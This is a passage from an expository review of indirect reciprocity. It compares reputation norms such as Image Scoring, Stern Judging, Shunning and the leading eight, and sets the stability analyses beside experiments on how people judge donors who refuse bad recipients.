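Theorists have tried to save simple scoring because the alternative requires observers to know a lot. To excuse Chidi for refusing Ana, people must know that Ana was bad, which depends on whom she refused and what those people had done before. Brandt and Sigmund doubt that people can always manage this. They add that people in experiments are often willing to pay to punish others, so a rule that leaves punishers worse off isn't obviously absurd. Some proposals for saving simple scoring combine reputation with repeated dealings between neighbours, and others change the scoring or the setting.

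Brandt and Sigmund propose that people learn about more of their neighbours as they grow older. A discriminator's current reputation depends on their last turn as donor, when they knew of fewer bad people and so were less likely to refuse help than they are now. The savings from refusing help therefore rise sooner than the damage to their reputation. A mixture of discriminators and unconditional helpers can then keep defectors out, if people are well informed on average and likely to live for more than one round. The model implies that people become less generous with age, but Brandt and Sigmund give no evidence that they do.

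Letting donors choose recipients may also remove the dilemma, since Chidi can avoid Ana and keep his good score by helping someone else. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* simulated players who could donate to anyone in their group or to nobody. Cooperation was almost universal, whereas random pairing produced the familiar cycles. This solution is convincing where people can choose whom to help, but it doesn't help a donor who comes across one particular person in need.

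In *Learning to cooperate via indirect reciprocity* (2011), Ulrich Berger keeps the random pairs but changes the scoring. Under his tolerant scoring, a donor considers two of the recipient's past decisions and refuses only if both were refusals. This stops mistakes from spreading. If everyone follows the rule and 5 percent of acts are recorded wrongly, donors refuse fewer than 3 requests in a thousand. Refusing a bad recipient also does the refuser little harm, since one refusal matters only in combination with another. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, tolerant discriminators gain 1.994, slightly more than unconditional helpers at 1.993 and far more than defectors at 0.29. Berger concludes that first-order information is enough for stable cooperation, meaning that donors need to know what a recipient did but not the reputations of the people the recipient helped or refused.

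Tolerant scoring can keep out people who never help, but not people who occasionally refuse. Someone who refuses 15 percent of recipients at random, whatever their reputation, gains 2.05, because most of these refusals go unpunished.

Berger and Grüne (2016), in *On the stability of cooperation under indirect reciprocity with first-order information*, attribute part of the problem to using only two scores, good and bad. They found that with a wider range of scores, like that in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, cooperation can become more stable, instead of collapsing, when people sometimes fail to give help they intended to give.

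Under generous scoring, people sometimes forgive a refusal, either by helping someone with a bad reputation or by overlooking the refusal when they judge that person. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* considers both kinds of generosity. If μ is 0.05 and donors help bad recipients 63 percent of the time, donors grant 97 percent of all requests, so generosity repairs most of the damage done by errors.

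Helping and refusing have the same payoff when donors forgive 63 percent of the time. Helping raises a donor's chance of a good reputation by 90 percentage points, and a good reputation removes a 37 percent chance of losing a benefit of 3. The expected gain from helping is therefore 1, which equals its cost. If donors forgave less, unconditional helpers would do best, and if they forgave more, defectors would.

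At exactly 63 percent, everyone gains 1.94 whether they help always, sometimes or never. Generous scoring is therefore neutrally stable at best, because rare rivals do just as well as generous scorers and nothing stops them from spreading by chance. If defectors spread this way, they gain an advantage. They refuse everyone, good or bad, so the more defectors there are, the less a good reputation is worth.

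### When a person's own record is enough

Clark and colleagues keep records that depend only on a person's own acts, and ask which games such records suit. They study encounters in which both partners choose at the same time whether to cooperate, and scale the payoffs so that each partner gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. The game then depends on two numbers, the gain *g* from defecting against a partner who cooperates and the loss *l* from cooperating with a partner who defects. The table compares one of their examples with the donation game in which both partners act as donors.

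| Your payoff | Donation game (*b* = 3, *c* = 1) | Example with a larger *l* |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 1 |
| You defect, your partner cooperates | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| You cooperate, your partner defects | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| ***g*** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ***l*** | 0.5 | 2.5 |

When a record only counts good deeds, a defection does the same harm to a person's future whoever the partner was. For people to cooperate with good partners, this harm must be larger than *g*, the gain from defecting against a cooperator. For them to defect against bad partners, it must be smaller than *l*, the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both conditions can hold only if *g* is smaller than *l*. In the donation game, *g* and *l* both equal *c*/(*b* − *c*) because a giver loses the same amount whatever the partner does, so no level of harm meets both conditions.

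When *g* is smaller than *l*, a player gives up less by cooperating if the partner cooperates too. Clark and colleagues give the example of animals mobbing a predator, which is much less risky for each animal when others join in.

For such games, they propose a strategy called tolerant grim trigger. Each person has a record that counts their defections, including acts of cooperation mistakenly recorded as defections. Two people cooperate if both counts are below a limit *K*, and otherwise both defect. Anyone who reaches the limit has a bad record for life, but people die and newcomers with clean records replace them. If *K* is too low, mistakes give nearly everyone a bad record, and if it is too high, people with clean records can defect for years at no risk.

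When lives are long and mistakes rare, the share *S* of people with good records must be larger than *g* and smaller than *l*/(1 + *l*), even with the best choice of *K*. If *S* were too low, newcomers would cheat, because they would meet too few good partners for a good record to be valuable. The upper limit comes from people who are one defection away from a bad record. They can expect to meet *S*/(1 − *S*) good partners before the first bad one, and each is worth 1 to them. If this total were more than *l*, they would cooperate even with a bad partner to protect their record, and nobody would be left to enforce the rule.

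Tolerant grim trigger can therefore work only if *g* < *l*/(1 + *l*). In the example with the larger *l*, the share of good records can be between 50 and 71 percent. In the donation game it would have to be above 50 percent and below 33 percent, which is impossible. No choice of benefit and cost changes this, because *g* equals *l* in the donation game and *l*/(1 + *l*) is always smaller than *l*. Clark and colleagues also show that when *g* is at least as large as *l*, no strategy that uses only people's own past acts can sustain cooperation and also make everyone strictly prefer to follow the strategy.

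Where the condition holds, cooperation is robust but incomplete. With 71 percent of people in good standing, both partners have good records in only about half of all meetings, and both defect in the rest. A society in which everyone always defects is also stable, and the model doesn't explain how people would get out of it.

Clark and colleagues call the donation game a "knife-edge case" that theorists have studied too much. That criticism is fair for business partnerships and shared work, where what each partner does affects what the other risks, but less so for help to a stranger. When Ana helps Ben, he is doing nothing at that moment that could change how much she gives up, so *g* and *l* are necessarily equal.

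The same three economists show in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (2020) that if records can reflect what both partners did, a community can sustain any behaviour that leaves people better off than they could make themselves alone. Records of only a person's own acts can sustain less. When help goes only one way, observers need to know something about the person the donor refused.

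## Which rules for judging others keep cooperation stable?

Observers who consider the recipient's reputation can excuse a donor for refusing to help a bad person, but they still have many rules to choose from. They might approve or disapprove of helping bad people, and they might hold a donor who is already bad to a different standard. In *How should we define goodness?* (2004), Ohtsuki and Iwasa checked every possible norm up to the third order. They assumed public assessment, so everyone in their model always agrees on who is good.

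### A search through 4,096 norms

A third-order norm combines one of 256 assessment rules with an action rule. The action rule determines whether the donor helps or refuses in each of four situations, since the donor and the recipient can each be good or bad. That makes 2⁴ = 16 action rules and 256 × 16 = 4,096 norms. Swapping the labels "good" and "bad" throughout a norm gives an equivalent norm, so only 2,080 are distinct.

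Ohtsuki and Iwasa singled out eight norms, which they named the leading eight and studied further in a 2006 paper. To qualify, a norm must be evolutionarily stable against the other 15 action rules, and people who follow it must nearly always cooperate despite occasional mistakes. The eight norms agree on most points.

| Donor | Recipient | The donor should | Reputation after helping | Reputation after refusing |
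|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | help | good | bad |
| good | bad | refuse | varies | good |
| bad | good | help | good | bad |
| bad | bad | varies | varies | varies |

The shared entries amount to four principles. Good people help good people, and keep their good reputation by doing so. When errors are rare, almost everyone is good, so cooperation depends mostly on how good people treat each other. Anyone who refuses to help a good recipient becomes bad, since otherwise people could save the cost of helping and still keep their good reputation.

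Under the third principle, justified defection, a good person refuses to help a bad one and keeps a good reputation. If good people helped everyone, no one would have a reason to avoid a bad reputation. Bad reputations would spread if refusing to help a bad person also made the donor bad, as it does under Image Scoring.

Lastly, a bad person can become good again by helping a good person. Ben may have a bad reputation only because the town made a mistake, and he can regain a good one by giving up 1 to help. A real defector has to give up the same amount.

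The eight norms differ in how they judge a donor in three situations, all involving a recipient with a bad reputation. The table shows the donor's new reputation in each situation, and what a bad donor should do on meeting a bad recipient.

| Norm | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient | Bad donor should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, Standing | good | good | bad | help |
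| L2, Consistent Standing | bad | good | bad | help |
| L3, Simple Standing | good | good | good | refuse |
| L4 | good | bad | good | refuse |
| L5 | bad | good | good | refuse |
| L6, Stern Judging | bad | bad | good | refuse |
| L7, Staying | good | bad | bad | refuse |
| L8, Judging | bad | bad | bad | refuse |

Each of the three judgments can go either way, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms. The search could not narrow down the norms further because the three judgments concern events that hardly ever happen. If one person in a hundred is bad, two bad people meet once in 10,000 encounters, and a good person who follows the norm never helps a bad one. The last column follows from the two before it. A bad donor should help a bad recipient only if helping earns a good reputation and refusing does not, because otherwise helping brings no advantage.

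### What a good reputation is worth

Testing a norm by hand requires knowing how many people have good reputations and how much a good reputation is worth. Glynatsi and colleagues derive both for any third-order norm and any error rate.

Let *R*(G,B) be the chance that a good donor has a good reputation after treating a bad recipient as the norm prescribes, and define *R*(G,G), *R*(B,G) and *R*(B,B) in the same way, with the donor's reputation first. If *h* is the share of good people, two good people meet with probability *h*², two bad people meet with probability (1 − *h*)², and so on. Once the share has settled, it satisfies

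*h* = *h*²*R*(G,G) + *h*(1 − *h*)[*R*(G,B) + *R*(B,G)] + (1 − *h*)²*R*(B,B).

The value of a good reputation, Δ*v*, is how much more a person who is good now will earn over all later rounds than a person who is bad now. The difference stays finite because both people's prospects eventually stop depending on where they started. It equals

Δ*v* = (*bx* − *cy*)/(1 − *z*).

Here *x* is how much more likely a good person is than a bad one to receive help, and *y* is how much more likely a good person is to give it. The last term, *z*, is how much more likely a good donor is than a bad donor to be good after the next act, so it measures how long reputations last. If a bad reputation is hard to lose, *z* is large and so is Δ*v*.

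Helping is worthwhile if the resulting increase in the donor's chance of a good reputation, multiplied by Δ*v*, exceeds the cost of helping, *c*. Glynatsi and colleagues prove that a norm is evolutionarily stable if and only if this product exceeds *c* in every situation where the norm prescribes help and is less than *c* in every situation where it prescribes refusal.

### Stern Judging, step by step

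Under Stern Judging, people earn a good reputation by helping the good and refusing the bad, and a bad one by doing the reverse. Suppose everyone is a discriminator. A donor who meets Ben, who is good, helps him, and a donor who meets Ana, who is bad, refuses her. Either way the rule prescribes a good reputation, and the donor gets one unless the town makes an assessment error, which happens with probability μ. All four values of *R* are therefore 1 − μ, and the equation reduces to

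*h* = 1 − μ.

When μ is 0.05, 95 percent of people have good reputations under Stern Judging, compared with half under Image Scoring. Mistakes spread under Image Scoring, but under Stern Judging a mistake affects only the person it is about, and only until that person next acts as a donor.

The value of a good reputation is also simple. Discriminators always help good people and never help bad people, so *x* is 1. They ignore their own reputation when they decide, so *y* is 0, and observers ignore it too, so *z* is 0. This leaves

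Δ*v* = *b*.

This matches the earlier calculation for Ana, in which a good reputation brought one extra benefit before her next turn as donor.

Now suppose Chidi meets Ben. If he helps, he will be good with probability 1 − μ, and if he refuses, with probability μ. Helping raises his chance of a good reputation by 1 − 2μ, so it pays if

(1 − 2μ)*b* > *c*.

With a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and 5 percent errors, helping Ben costs Chidi 1 now and brings him 2.7 later. If Chidi meets Ana instead, helping her would lower his chance of a good reputation from 95 to 5 percent. He would lose 2.7 later on top of the cost of 1, so he refuses. Refusing Ana is the better choice whenever people judge correctly more often than not.

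Stern Judging can therefore remain stable despite many errors when help is valuable. It is stable with fewer than a third of judgments wrong if the benefit of help is three times the cost, but the limit falls to about 8 percent if the benefit is only 1.2 times the cost.

### Shunning and its relatives

Shunning differs from Stern Judging only in that observers disapprove of refusing to help bad people. Under both rules, they approve of helping good people and disapprove of refusing them or helping bad people. So under Shunning, if Ana has a bad reputation, Chidi gets one too by either helping or refusing her.

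Apart from errors, discriminators therefore end up with the same reputation as the last recipient they met. This also happens under Image Scoring, so *h* again settles at 1/2 and donors refuse half of all requests.

Yet Shunning is stable. Helping Ana can't improve Chidi's reputation, so he avoids the cost by refusing. When he meets Ben, helping raises his chance of a good reputation by as much as under Stern Judging, so he helps. The table compares average payoffs over one turn as donor and one as recipient when everyone else is a discriminator, with a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and 5 percent errors.

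| Rule for judging | Share with good reputations | Discriminator | Lone unconditional helper | Lone defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Standing | 95% | 1.90 | 1.85 | 0.29 |
| Stern Judging | 95% | 1.90 | 1.72 | 0.29 |
| Shunning | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Image Scoring | 50% | 1.00 | 1.85 | 0.15 |

A rule can fail because deviants do better than people who follow it, as unconditional helpers do under Image Scoring, or because people follow it and gain little. Under Shunning, someone who tries to be kinder than the norm requires ends up even worse off than those who follow it.

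Simple Standing and Stern Judging produce the same share of good people and the same payoff. Glynatsi and colleagues point out that they are also stable under exactly the same condition, which is surprising because Stern Judging has often done best in evolutionary simulations. They explain its success by the larger losses of deviants. Someone who helps everybody earns 0.05 less than the discriminators under Simple Standing. The gap is more than three times as large under Stern Judging, where helping a bad person gives the donor a bad reputation. Glynatsi and colleagues also averaged over all 15 possible deviant action rules, with each kind of error at 10 percent, and found a larger gap under Stern Judging whether donors gave up little or much to help.

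### Stability when errors are common

Earlier theorists mostly studied whether a norm was stable as errors became vanishingly rare, the easiest case to analyse because almost everybody then has a good reputation. The exact conditions also apply when errors are frequent, and they show differences among the leading eight that the original search could not.

With the same numbers as before, a good reputation is worth 3 under four of the norms: Simple Standing, Stern Judging, L4 and L5. It is worth 2.90 under Standing and Consistent Standing, where bad donors help bad recipients, so a bad reputation does slightly less harm. It is worth 3.15 under Staying and Judging, where a bad person who meets another bad person stays bad whatever they do, so a bad reputation lasts a little longer.

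The differences grow with the error rate. If a fifth of judgments are wrong, Stern Judging and Simple Standing are stable only if the benefit of cooperation is at least 1.67 times its cost, while Staying needs only 1.43 times. Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that Staying is stable over the widest range of conditions. But a norm that is stable over a wider range doesn't necessarily bring more cooperation. At 5 percent errors, the share of people with good reputations is a fraction of a percentage point lower under Staying than under Stern Judging.

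The analysis also covers other kinds of mistake. A donor may fail to give help they intended, with probability μₑ, or observers may mistake a refusal for help, with probability ε. Under Stern Judging and Simple Standing the condition becomes

*b*/*c* > 1/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε)].

If each kind of mistake happens 10 percent of the time, the benefit has to be at least 1.54 times the cost. Wrong judgments do the most harm because they can make a good person look bad or a bad person look good, so they count double.

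Glynatsi and colleagues show that stable norms in indirect reciprocity can support any level of cooperation. Their equilibria therefore can't be reduced to a short list, unlike those of direct reciprocity strategies that remember only the last round, which have just four kinds. The conditions for stability restrict only the difference between the reputations that helping and refusing earn, not how many people end up with a good reputation overall.

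Never helping anyone is also stable, whatever the assessment rule. Suppose a town judges by Stern Judging but nobody ever helps anyone. A good reputation then brings no help, so Δ*v* is 0, and a person who starts helping good people gives something up and gets nothing back. The calculation therefore shows that a community can keep one of the leading eight norms once its members share it, but not how people who had never cooperated would come to share one, or what would happen if neighbours followed different norms.

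Glynatsi and colleagues also identify norms, which they call equalizers, that give every deviant the same payoff as everyone else. These norms assign reputations with probabilities chosen so that a donor's expected gain from helping equals its cost. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, helping must raise the probability of a good reputation by 1/3 in every situation.

Generous scoring with 63 percent forgiveness is an equalizer. Under another equalizer, Cautious Scoring, observers always approve of helping good people and never approve of refusing bad people. They approve of refusing good people 63 percent of the time and of helping bad people 37 percent. Half the population is then good, and everyone gains 1.00. All equalizers, including generous scoring, are neutrally stable at best.

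### Sixteen more norms, and rules with an element of chance

Sixteen norms besides the leading eight pass the test when errors are very rare. Murase and Hilbe (2023) identified them in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* and call them the secondary sixteen. They also proved that no further norms of this type exist, and confirmed the result by computer.

The secondary sixteen share the first three principles with the leading eight but restore lost reputations differently. A bad donor who meets a good recipient should refuse to help, and becomes good by refusing. Each of four other judgments can be either good or bad, which gives 2⁴ = 16 norms.

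These norms are stable only if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Suppose Chidi, who is good, refuses to help Ben and becomes bad. He saves 1. Before his next turn as donor he misses, on average, one benefit worth 3. On that turn he refuses again, as the norm prescribes, so he saves another 1 and becomes good again. Altogether he has saved 2 and lost 3. Under the leading eight he would have had to help on that second turn to become good again, so he would have saved only 1, which is why those norms are stable whenever the benefit exceeds the cost.

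Errors also reduce cooperation more under the lenient norms. If every kind of error has the same small probability, the refusal rate is about four times that probability under the leading eight and about seven times under the secondary sixteen. Some norms that also change the recipient's reputation recover from errors faster than either group, but they need a larger benefit to be stable.

Murase and Hilbe consider the leading eight more natural because people in many cultures make costly apologies. They suggest that human norms may have evolved where the benefit of receiving help was only slightly greater than the cost of giving it. This is speculative, because costly apologies could serve other purposes, and the calculation shows only that forgiveness that requires little of the offender would be unstable under those conditions.

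Murase and Hilbe also consider rules that involve chance, so the same act sometimes earns a good reputation and sometimes a bad one. Such rules reasonably describe a community that forgives some offences or doesn't always accept an excuse. The four principles then need to hold only part of the time.

In one of their examples, people who refuse a good recipient become bad 70 percent of the time, good people who refuse a bad recipient become bad 50 percent of the time, and bad people who help a good recipient become good 70 percent of the time. When errors are rare, cooperation is still nearly complete and is stable whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Bad reputations must disappear faster than they spread. Here, each bad person recovers on 70 percent of turns as donor and spoils the reputation of 50 percent of the good people who refuse them, so the number of bad people shrinks. If the two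 percentages were 40 and 50, it would grow.

We can see the effect of partial excuses by letting observers approve of a justified defection with probability *p* and gradually raising *p* from 0 (Shunning) to 1 (Stern Judging).

| Chance that observers excuse a justified defection | Good people, 5% errors | Good people, 0.1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Shunning) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 99.8% |
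| 1 (Stern Judging) | 95% | 99.9% |

All of these norms are stable at a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. A community that seldom makes mistakes needs to excuse only one justified defection in ten to keep almost everyone in good standing, but a community that often makes mistakes has to excuse a larger share.

Probabilistic judgments can also make the lenient norms stable at lower benefits. If bad donors who refuse good recipients become good only a tenth of the time, and the other judgments stay as strict as possible, the benefit needs to be only 1.1 times the cost. A person who cheats then remains bad for ten turns on average and gets no help during that time.

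### More than two reputations

People seldom divide their neighbours neatly into good and bad, so the four principles may be a product of having only two labels. Murase, Kim and Baek (2021), in *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations*, added a third label, neutral, and used a supercomputer to check all the third-order norms, about 33 billion after leaving out those that differ only in what the labels are called. They kept the norms under which donors helped in at least 99 percent of encounters when errors had a probability of 0.1 percent, and under which no deviant action rule did better, for any benefit from 1.1 to 10 times the cost of helping.

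Of these norms, 2,067,861 passed, or about one in 16,000. Just over half of those that passed work like the leading eight, and the neutral label plays no real part in them. In the others, some of the principles hold in a looser form.

More than a quarter of the successful norms only partly excuse justified defection. Under some of them, Chidi becomes neutral when he refuses Ana, as he should, and the next good person he asks for help refuses him. This is unfair to Chidi but does little damage overall, because neutral people become good again at their next turn as donor and remain rare. With only two labels, he would become bad instead, and bad reputations would spread as they do under Shunning.

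About a third of the norms let bad people recover only in stages. Under one of them, oddly, a bad person becomes neutral by helping a good person, and then becomes good only by refusing to help one. This norm is stable because the single act of help cancels what the offender saved by cheating. Some norms also create lasting inequality. Under one, more than a fifth of people are neutral when the error rate is 5 percent, and they receive less help than the rest because neutral people refuse to help one another.

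Murase and colleagues conclude that successful norms of any kind probably need most people to cooperate, observers to identify defectors, punishment to be at least partly excused, and forgiveness, which may take time. For systems with more than three labels, this is a conjecture. Passing their test does not show that a norm is plausible. For example, nobody has found a community that demands rudeness as the last step of an apology. A computer search does not select for norms that people could understand or would accept.

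Lee, Murase and Baek (2021), in *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, went further and let both reputation and help take any value from 0 to 1. They start from a population in which everyone gives full help and has a perfect reputation, and ask whether a person gains by giving slightly less. The answer depends on three quantities:

*b*/*c* > (1 − *k*)/(*st*).

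Here *s* is how strongly a donor's reputation falls when they give less, *t* is how strongly donors reduce their help when a recipient's reputation falls, and *k* is the share of an old reputation that carries over after a new act. If both reactions are at full strength and nothing carries over, the condition is *b* > *c*, as for the leading eight. If both are at half strength and nothing carries over, the benefit must be more than four times the cost. If half of the old reputation carries over as well, the benefit must be more than twice the cost.

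If a community reacts mildly to small lapses, help must therefore be more valuable for cooperation to stay stable, unless the community also has a long memory. This result covers only small deviations, so someone who never helps could still invade under a norm that discourages helping slightly less. The model also allows opinions to differ, and small disagreements can then undo strict norms such as Stern Judging.

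### How complicated does a norm need to be?

Both strict and lenient norms can be stable, and some successful norms are bizarre. In *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018) examined whether complicated rules bring any advantage. They added a fourth piece of information, the recipient's previous reputation, which lets an observer tell a person who has been bad for some time from one who has only just become bad. This gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible assessment rules.

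One measure of a rule's complexity is the number of conditions in the shortest logical statement of when a donor gets a good reputation. It ranges from 0 to 32.

| Norm | A donor becomes good if | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | they helped | 1 |
| Simple Standing | they helped, or the recipient was bad | 2 |
| Stern Judging | they helped and the recipient was good, or they refused and the recipient was bad | 4 |
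| Judging | they helped and the recipient was good, or they refused, the recipient was bad and they were good themselves | 5 |

For each norm, Santos and colleagues simulated a population of 50 people who began with random strategies and tended to copy those who earned more. The benefit was five times the cost, and each kind of error had a probability of 1 percent. They judged each norm by the share of encounters in which donors helped.

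Stern Judging brought cooperation above 90 percent, and more complex rules did not do noticeably better. Only about 2 percent of the 256 third-order rules and 0.2 percent of the fourth-order rules reached the same level. Simple Standing did well when people's strategies could use at most third-order information, but cooperation broke down when strategies could also take the recipient's past into account.

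Under the successful fourth-order norms, helping a recipient who has been good for some time makes the donor good, and refusing makes the donor bad. If the recipient has been bad for some time, a good donor stays good by refusing and becomes bad by helping. Only four of the leading eight fit this pattern (Consistent Standing, L5, Stern Judging and Judging), and these brought the most cooperation. So how a norm judges a good person who helps a bad one matters a great deal once many strategies compete, although it looked optional in the original search.

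The payoffs calculated above suggest why. Under Simple Standing, a small population can easily drift from discriminators to unconditional helpers, which lets defectors in. Under Stern Judging, helping everybody lowers a player's payoff enough to prevent this drift. Glynatsi and colleagues' finding about the size of the deviants' losses supports this explanation, although Santos and colleagues did not test it directly.

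Santos and colleagues then penalized complicated strategies by deducting a tenth of the cost of helping from players' payoffs for each condition in their strategy. Stern Judging stood out even more, because people can follow it with the very simple strategy of helping the good and refusing the bad. The results were similar when the fourth piece of information was the donor's past reputation instead of the recipient's, and when the researchers varied population size and error rates.

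These simulations do more than test stability, since they show cooperation arising among people who begin with random strategies. But the researchers assigned each population a fixed norm that everyone used to judge others, so only the ways of acting evolved. The complexity measure is also incomplete, because it counts the conditions in a rule but not the effort of finding out whether they are met. In the model, every observer learns the recipient's reputation without effort.

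## Which rules do people use when they judge others?

Many norms can keep cooperation stable, so theory alone does not establish which ones people use. Under all the main rules, helping someone with a good reputation is good and refusing to help them is bad. The rules differ on how to judge someone who helps or refuses a person with a bad reputation, so experimenters look at what happens to people who have done either.

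| Rule | Reputation after helping a bad recipient | Reputation after refusing a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | good | bad |
| Simple Standing | good | good |
| Stern Judging | bad | good |
| Shunning | bad | bad |
| Staying | unchanged | unchanged |

Suppose Chidi refuses to help Ana, who has a bad reputation, and then asks Ben for help. If Ben judges by Image Scoring or Shunning, he refuses Chidi. If he judges by Simple Standing or Stern Judging, he treats the refusal as justified defection and helps. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* proposed a norm called Staying, under which Ben doesn't judge the refusal and acts on his earlier opinion of Chidi. Ben's response therefore shows whether he considers Ana's reputation when he judges a refusal. If Chidi had helped Ana instead, Ben's response would show whether he is strict or lenient.

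### What people do when they play for money

Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, tested whether people judge others by image scoring or by standing. They ran 23 groups of seven people for 16 rounds and secretly told one player in each group to refuse every request. Under either rule, people who base their help on reputation should refuse this player. The rules differ on whether doing so should damage their own reputation.

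Other players refused those who had refused the constant refuser almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. Those who had refused him seem to have expected this, because they made up for it by being more generous to everyone else. They would not have needed to if they had trusted others to excuse the refusal.

The researchers told 12 of the groups whom each player had helped or refused, and showed the other 11 only the players' own choices. The extra information made no obvious difference, but this was a weak test because everyone had watched all the earlier rounds and could remember the missing details.

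Milinski later suggested why people might prefer the cruder rule. To judge Chidi's refusal of Ana, Ben has to trace a chain of earlier refusals, and one missing link leaves him unable to decide. If he simply counts Chidi's acts and gets a score of +15, a few missing acts hardly matter. The argument is strong where people have to work out reputations from a record of acts, but weaker where a town already agrees about Ana, because then Ben needs only the town's opinion of her.

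Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005), in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, varied what donors knew about recipients. They had 192 students at Penn State University play 14 rounds, in which no two students met twice. A donor could pay to give the recipient $1.25, at a cost of $0.25 in half of the sessions and $0.75 in the rest. Some donors knew nothing about the recipient, and some knew what the recipient had done on their last turn as donor. Others also knew what the recipient's partner in that earlier round had done on their own last turn as donor.

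Students gave more when they had more information. At the higher cost, both sessions with the fullest information had more giving than both sessions with only the recipient's last act, and these had more than both sessions with no information. That exact order would occur by chance about one time in 90. At the lower cost, giving was again highest with the fullest information, but the other sessions were in no clear order, and students gave 75 percent of the time even when they knew nothing.

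When donors knew only a recipient's last act, they gave to 60 percent of recipients who had given and 39 percent of those who had refused. When they also knew whom the act had been towards, they gave to 80 and 35 percent, respectively. The extra information therefore helped the recipients who had given, which is not what the theory of justified defection would suggest. The next table divides the recipients further.

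| What the recipient had last done | Share who received a gift |
|---|---|
| Gave to someone who had given | 85% |
| Gave to someone who had refused | 58% |
| Refused someone who had given | 33% |
| Refused someone who had refused | 36% |

Donors hardly distinguished between justified and unjustified refusals, but they did distinguish between gifts to deserving and undeserving people, as one would expect under Stern Judging or Shunning. The 27-point gap between the two kinds of giver is probably an overestimate, because it combines both cost levels, and giving was most common when the cost was low. Within each cost level, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Milinski considers these results similar to his own, which is fair for refusals but not for gifts.

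### Do people want to know the context?

Bolton and colleagues showed donors the context of each act. In *Reputation-based cooperation*, Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016) let donors request it. The 160 participants, in Amsterdam and Groningen, played 100 rounds in groups of ten. A donor could give up 200 points so that the recipient got 250. The screen showed the recipient's last three decisions, and in 12 of the 16 groups the donor could click on a decision to see what the recipient had known when making it. Clicking was free in six of these groups and cost 5 points in the other six.

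Donors clicked for context in roughly a third of the decisions where they could. They mostly asked about refusals, which made up 62.5 percent of requests when clicking was free and 87.5 percent when it cost something. They clicked most often when the recipient had a mixed record, which suggests that they used the context to decide when the record was unclear.

What participants found out affected their choices. The researchers' regression implies that, other things being equal, the odds of helping a recipient who had refused someone were about 16 times higher if that person never helped than if that person always did. For a recipient who had given help, the odds were less than three times higher if the help had gone to someone who always helped rather than someone who never did. Swakman and colleagues conclude that people are closer to standing than to judging, a stricter rule that also condemns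 helping the undeserving.

The largest group of participants responded only to what the recipient had done. They helped 4 percent of recipients who had refused three times and 81 percent of those who had helped three times. A substantial minority used the context, and all but one of them used it to judge refusals. This is good evidence that some people excuse justified defection, but donors chose whether to click for the context, and those who did may care about it more than others do. In an earlier experiment by Ule and colleagues, donors could also pay to look up the context, and conditional helpers who ignored it were about twice as common as those who used it.

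In *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*, Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019) find that several strategies, reflecting different moral judgments, coexist in every cooperative equilibrium of their model, so a mixture of rules need not be a sign of confusion. In their experiment, more than three quarters of the participants played strategies from the predicted set.

Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence of selective inattention in reputation-based cooperation*, let people choose what to learn about a recipient. In their experiment, 152 students in Japan played more than 50 rounds with computer-simulated partners, and helping cost 100 points and gave the recipient 300. For each of the recipient's last five decisions, a student could uncover what the recipient had done, how helpful the other person in that decision had been, or both. Students could uncover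 up to four of these ten items for free. They uncovered two of each kind in 38 percent of decisions and only the recipient's acts in 25 percent.

When students first saw that the recipient had helped someone, their decisions did not depend on whom the recipient had helped. Those who first saw a refusal were more willing to help the recipient if the refused person had a poor record. When students instead learned about the other person first, the recipient's act mattered a great deal if that person was good but had no significant effect if that person was bad. Okada and colleagues call this last result selective inattention and regard it as evidence for Staying.

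Simple Standing explains the result about bad recipients at least as well as Staying does. Under Simple Standing any act towards a bad person is good, so an observer who knows the recipient was bad doesn't need to look at the act. The rule also predicts the other three results, including the one about help, whereas under Staying it should matter whether the help went to a good person. The result about bad recipients also rests on only 254 of the 6,232 decisions analysed, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect.

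### What people say when they only judge

Players in these games don't say what they think of each other, so experimenters have to infer it from whether they help. This inference can be wrong, because a donor may refuse simply to save money. Other researchers instead describe an act and ask people what they think of the person who did it.

*Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) reports three experiments on how people judge someone who agrees or refuses to help. Each had 200 participants, recruited online in Japan. In the first scenario, a restaurant worker asks a colleague to take over a night shift. In the second, someone asks a neighbour for personal advice, and the third is a donation game. The person asking is either helpful and well liked or has a bad reputation. Participants rated how reliable they found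 the person who agreed or refused, how much they liked them and how much they sympathized with them. The three ratings add up to a score from 3 to 15, with a midpoint of 9. The table gives the median scores.

| Act | Restaurant | Neighbours | Donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good person | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Refused a good person | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Helped a bad person | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refused a bad person | 9 | 9 | 9 |

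The median score for justified defection is exactly in the middle in all three. The scores form a single peak there, so participants neither praised nor condemned the refusal. If half had approved, as under Simple Standing, and half had disapproved, as under Image Scoring, the scores would have formed two peaks. Yamamoto and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people were withholding judgment or did not know what to think.

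Participants also approved of helping a bad person. In the restaurant scenario, they read that colleagues, "including you", disliked the worker who kept avoiding night shifts. Participants still thought nearly as well of someone who covered for her as of someone who covered for a popular colleague. Under both Stern Judging and Shunning, helping a bad person counts as bad.

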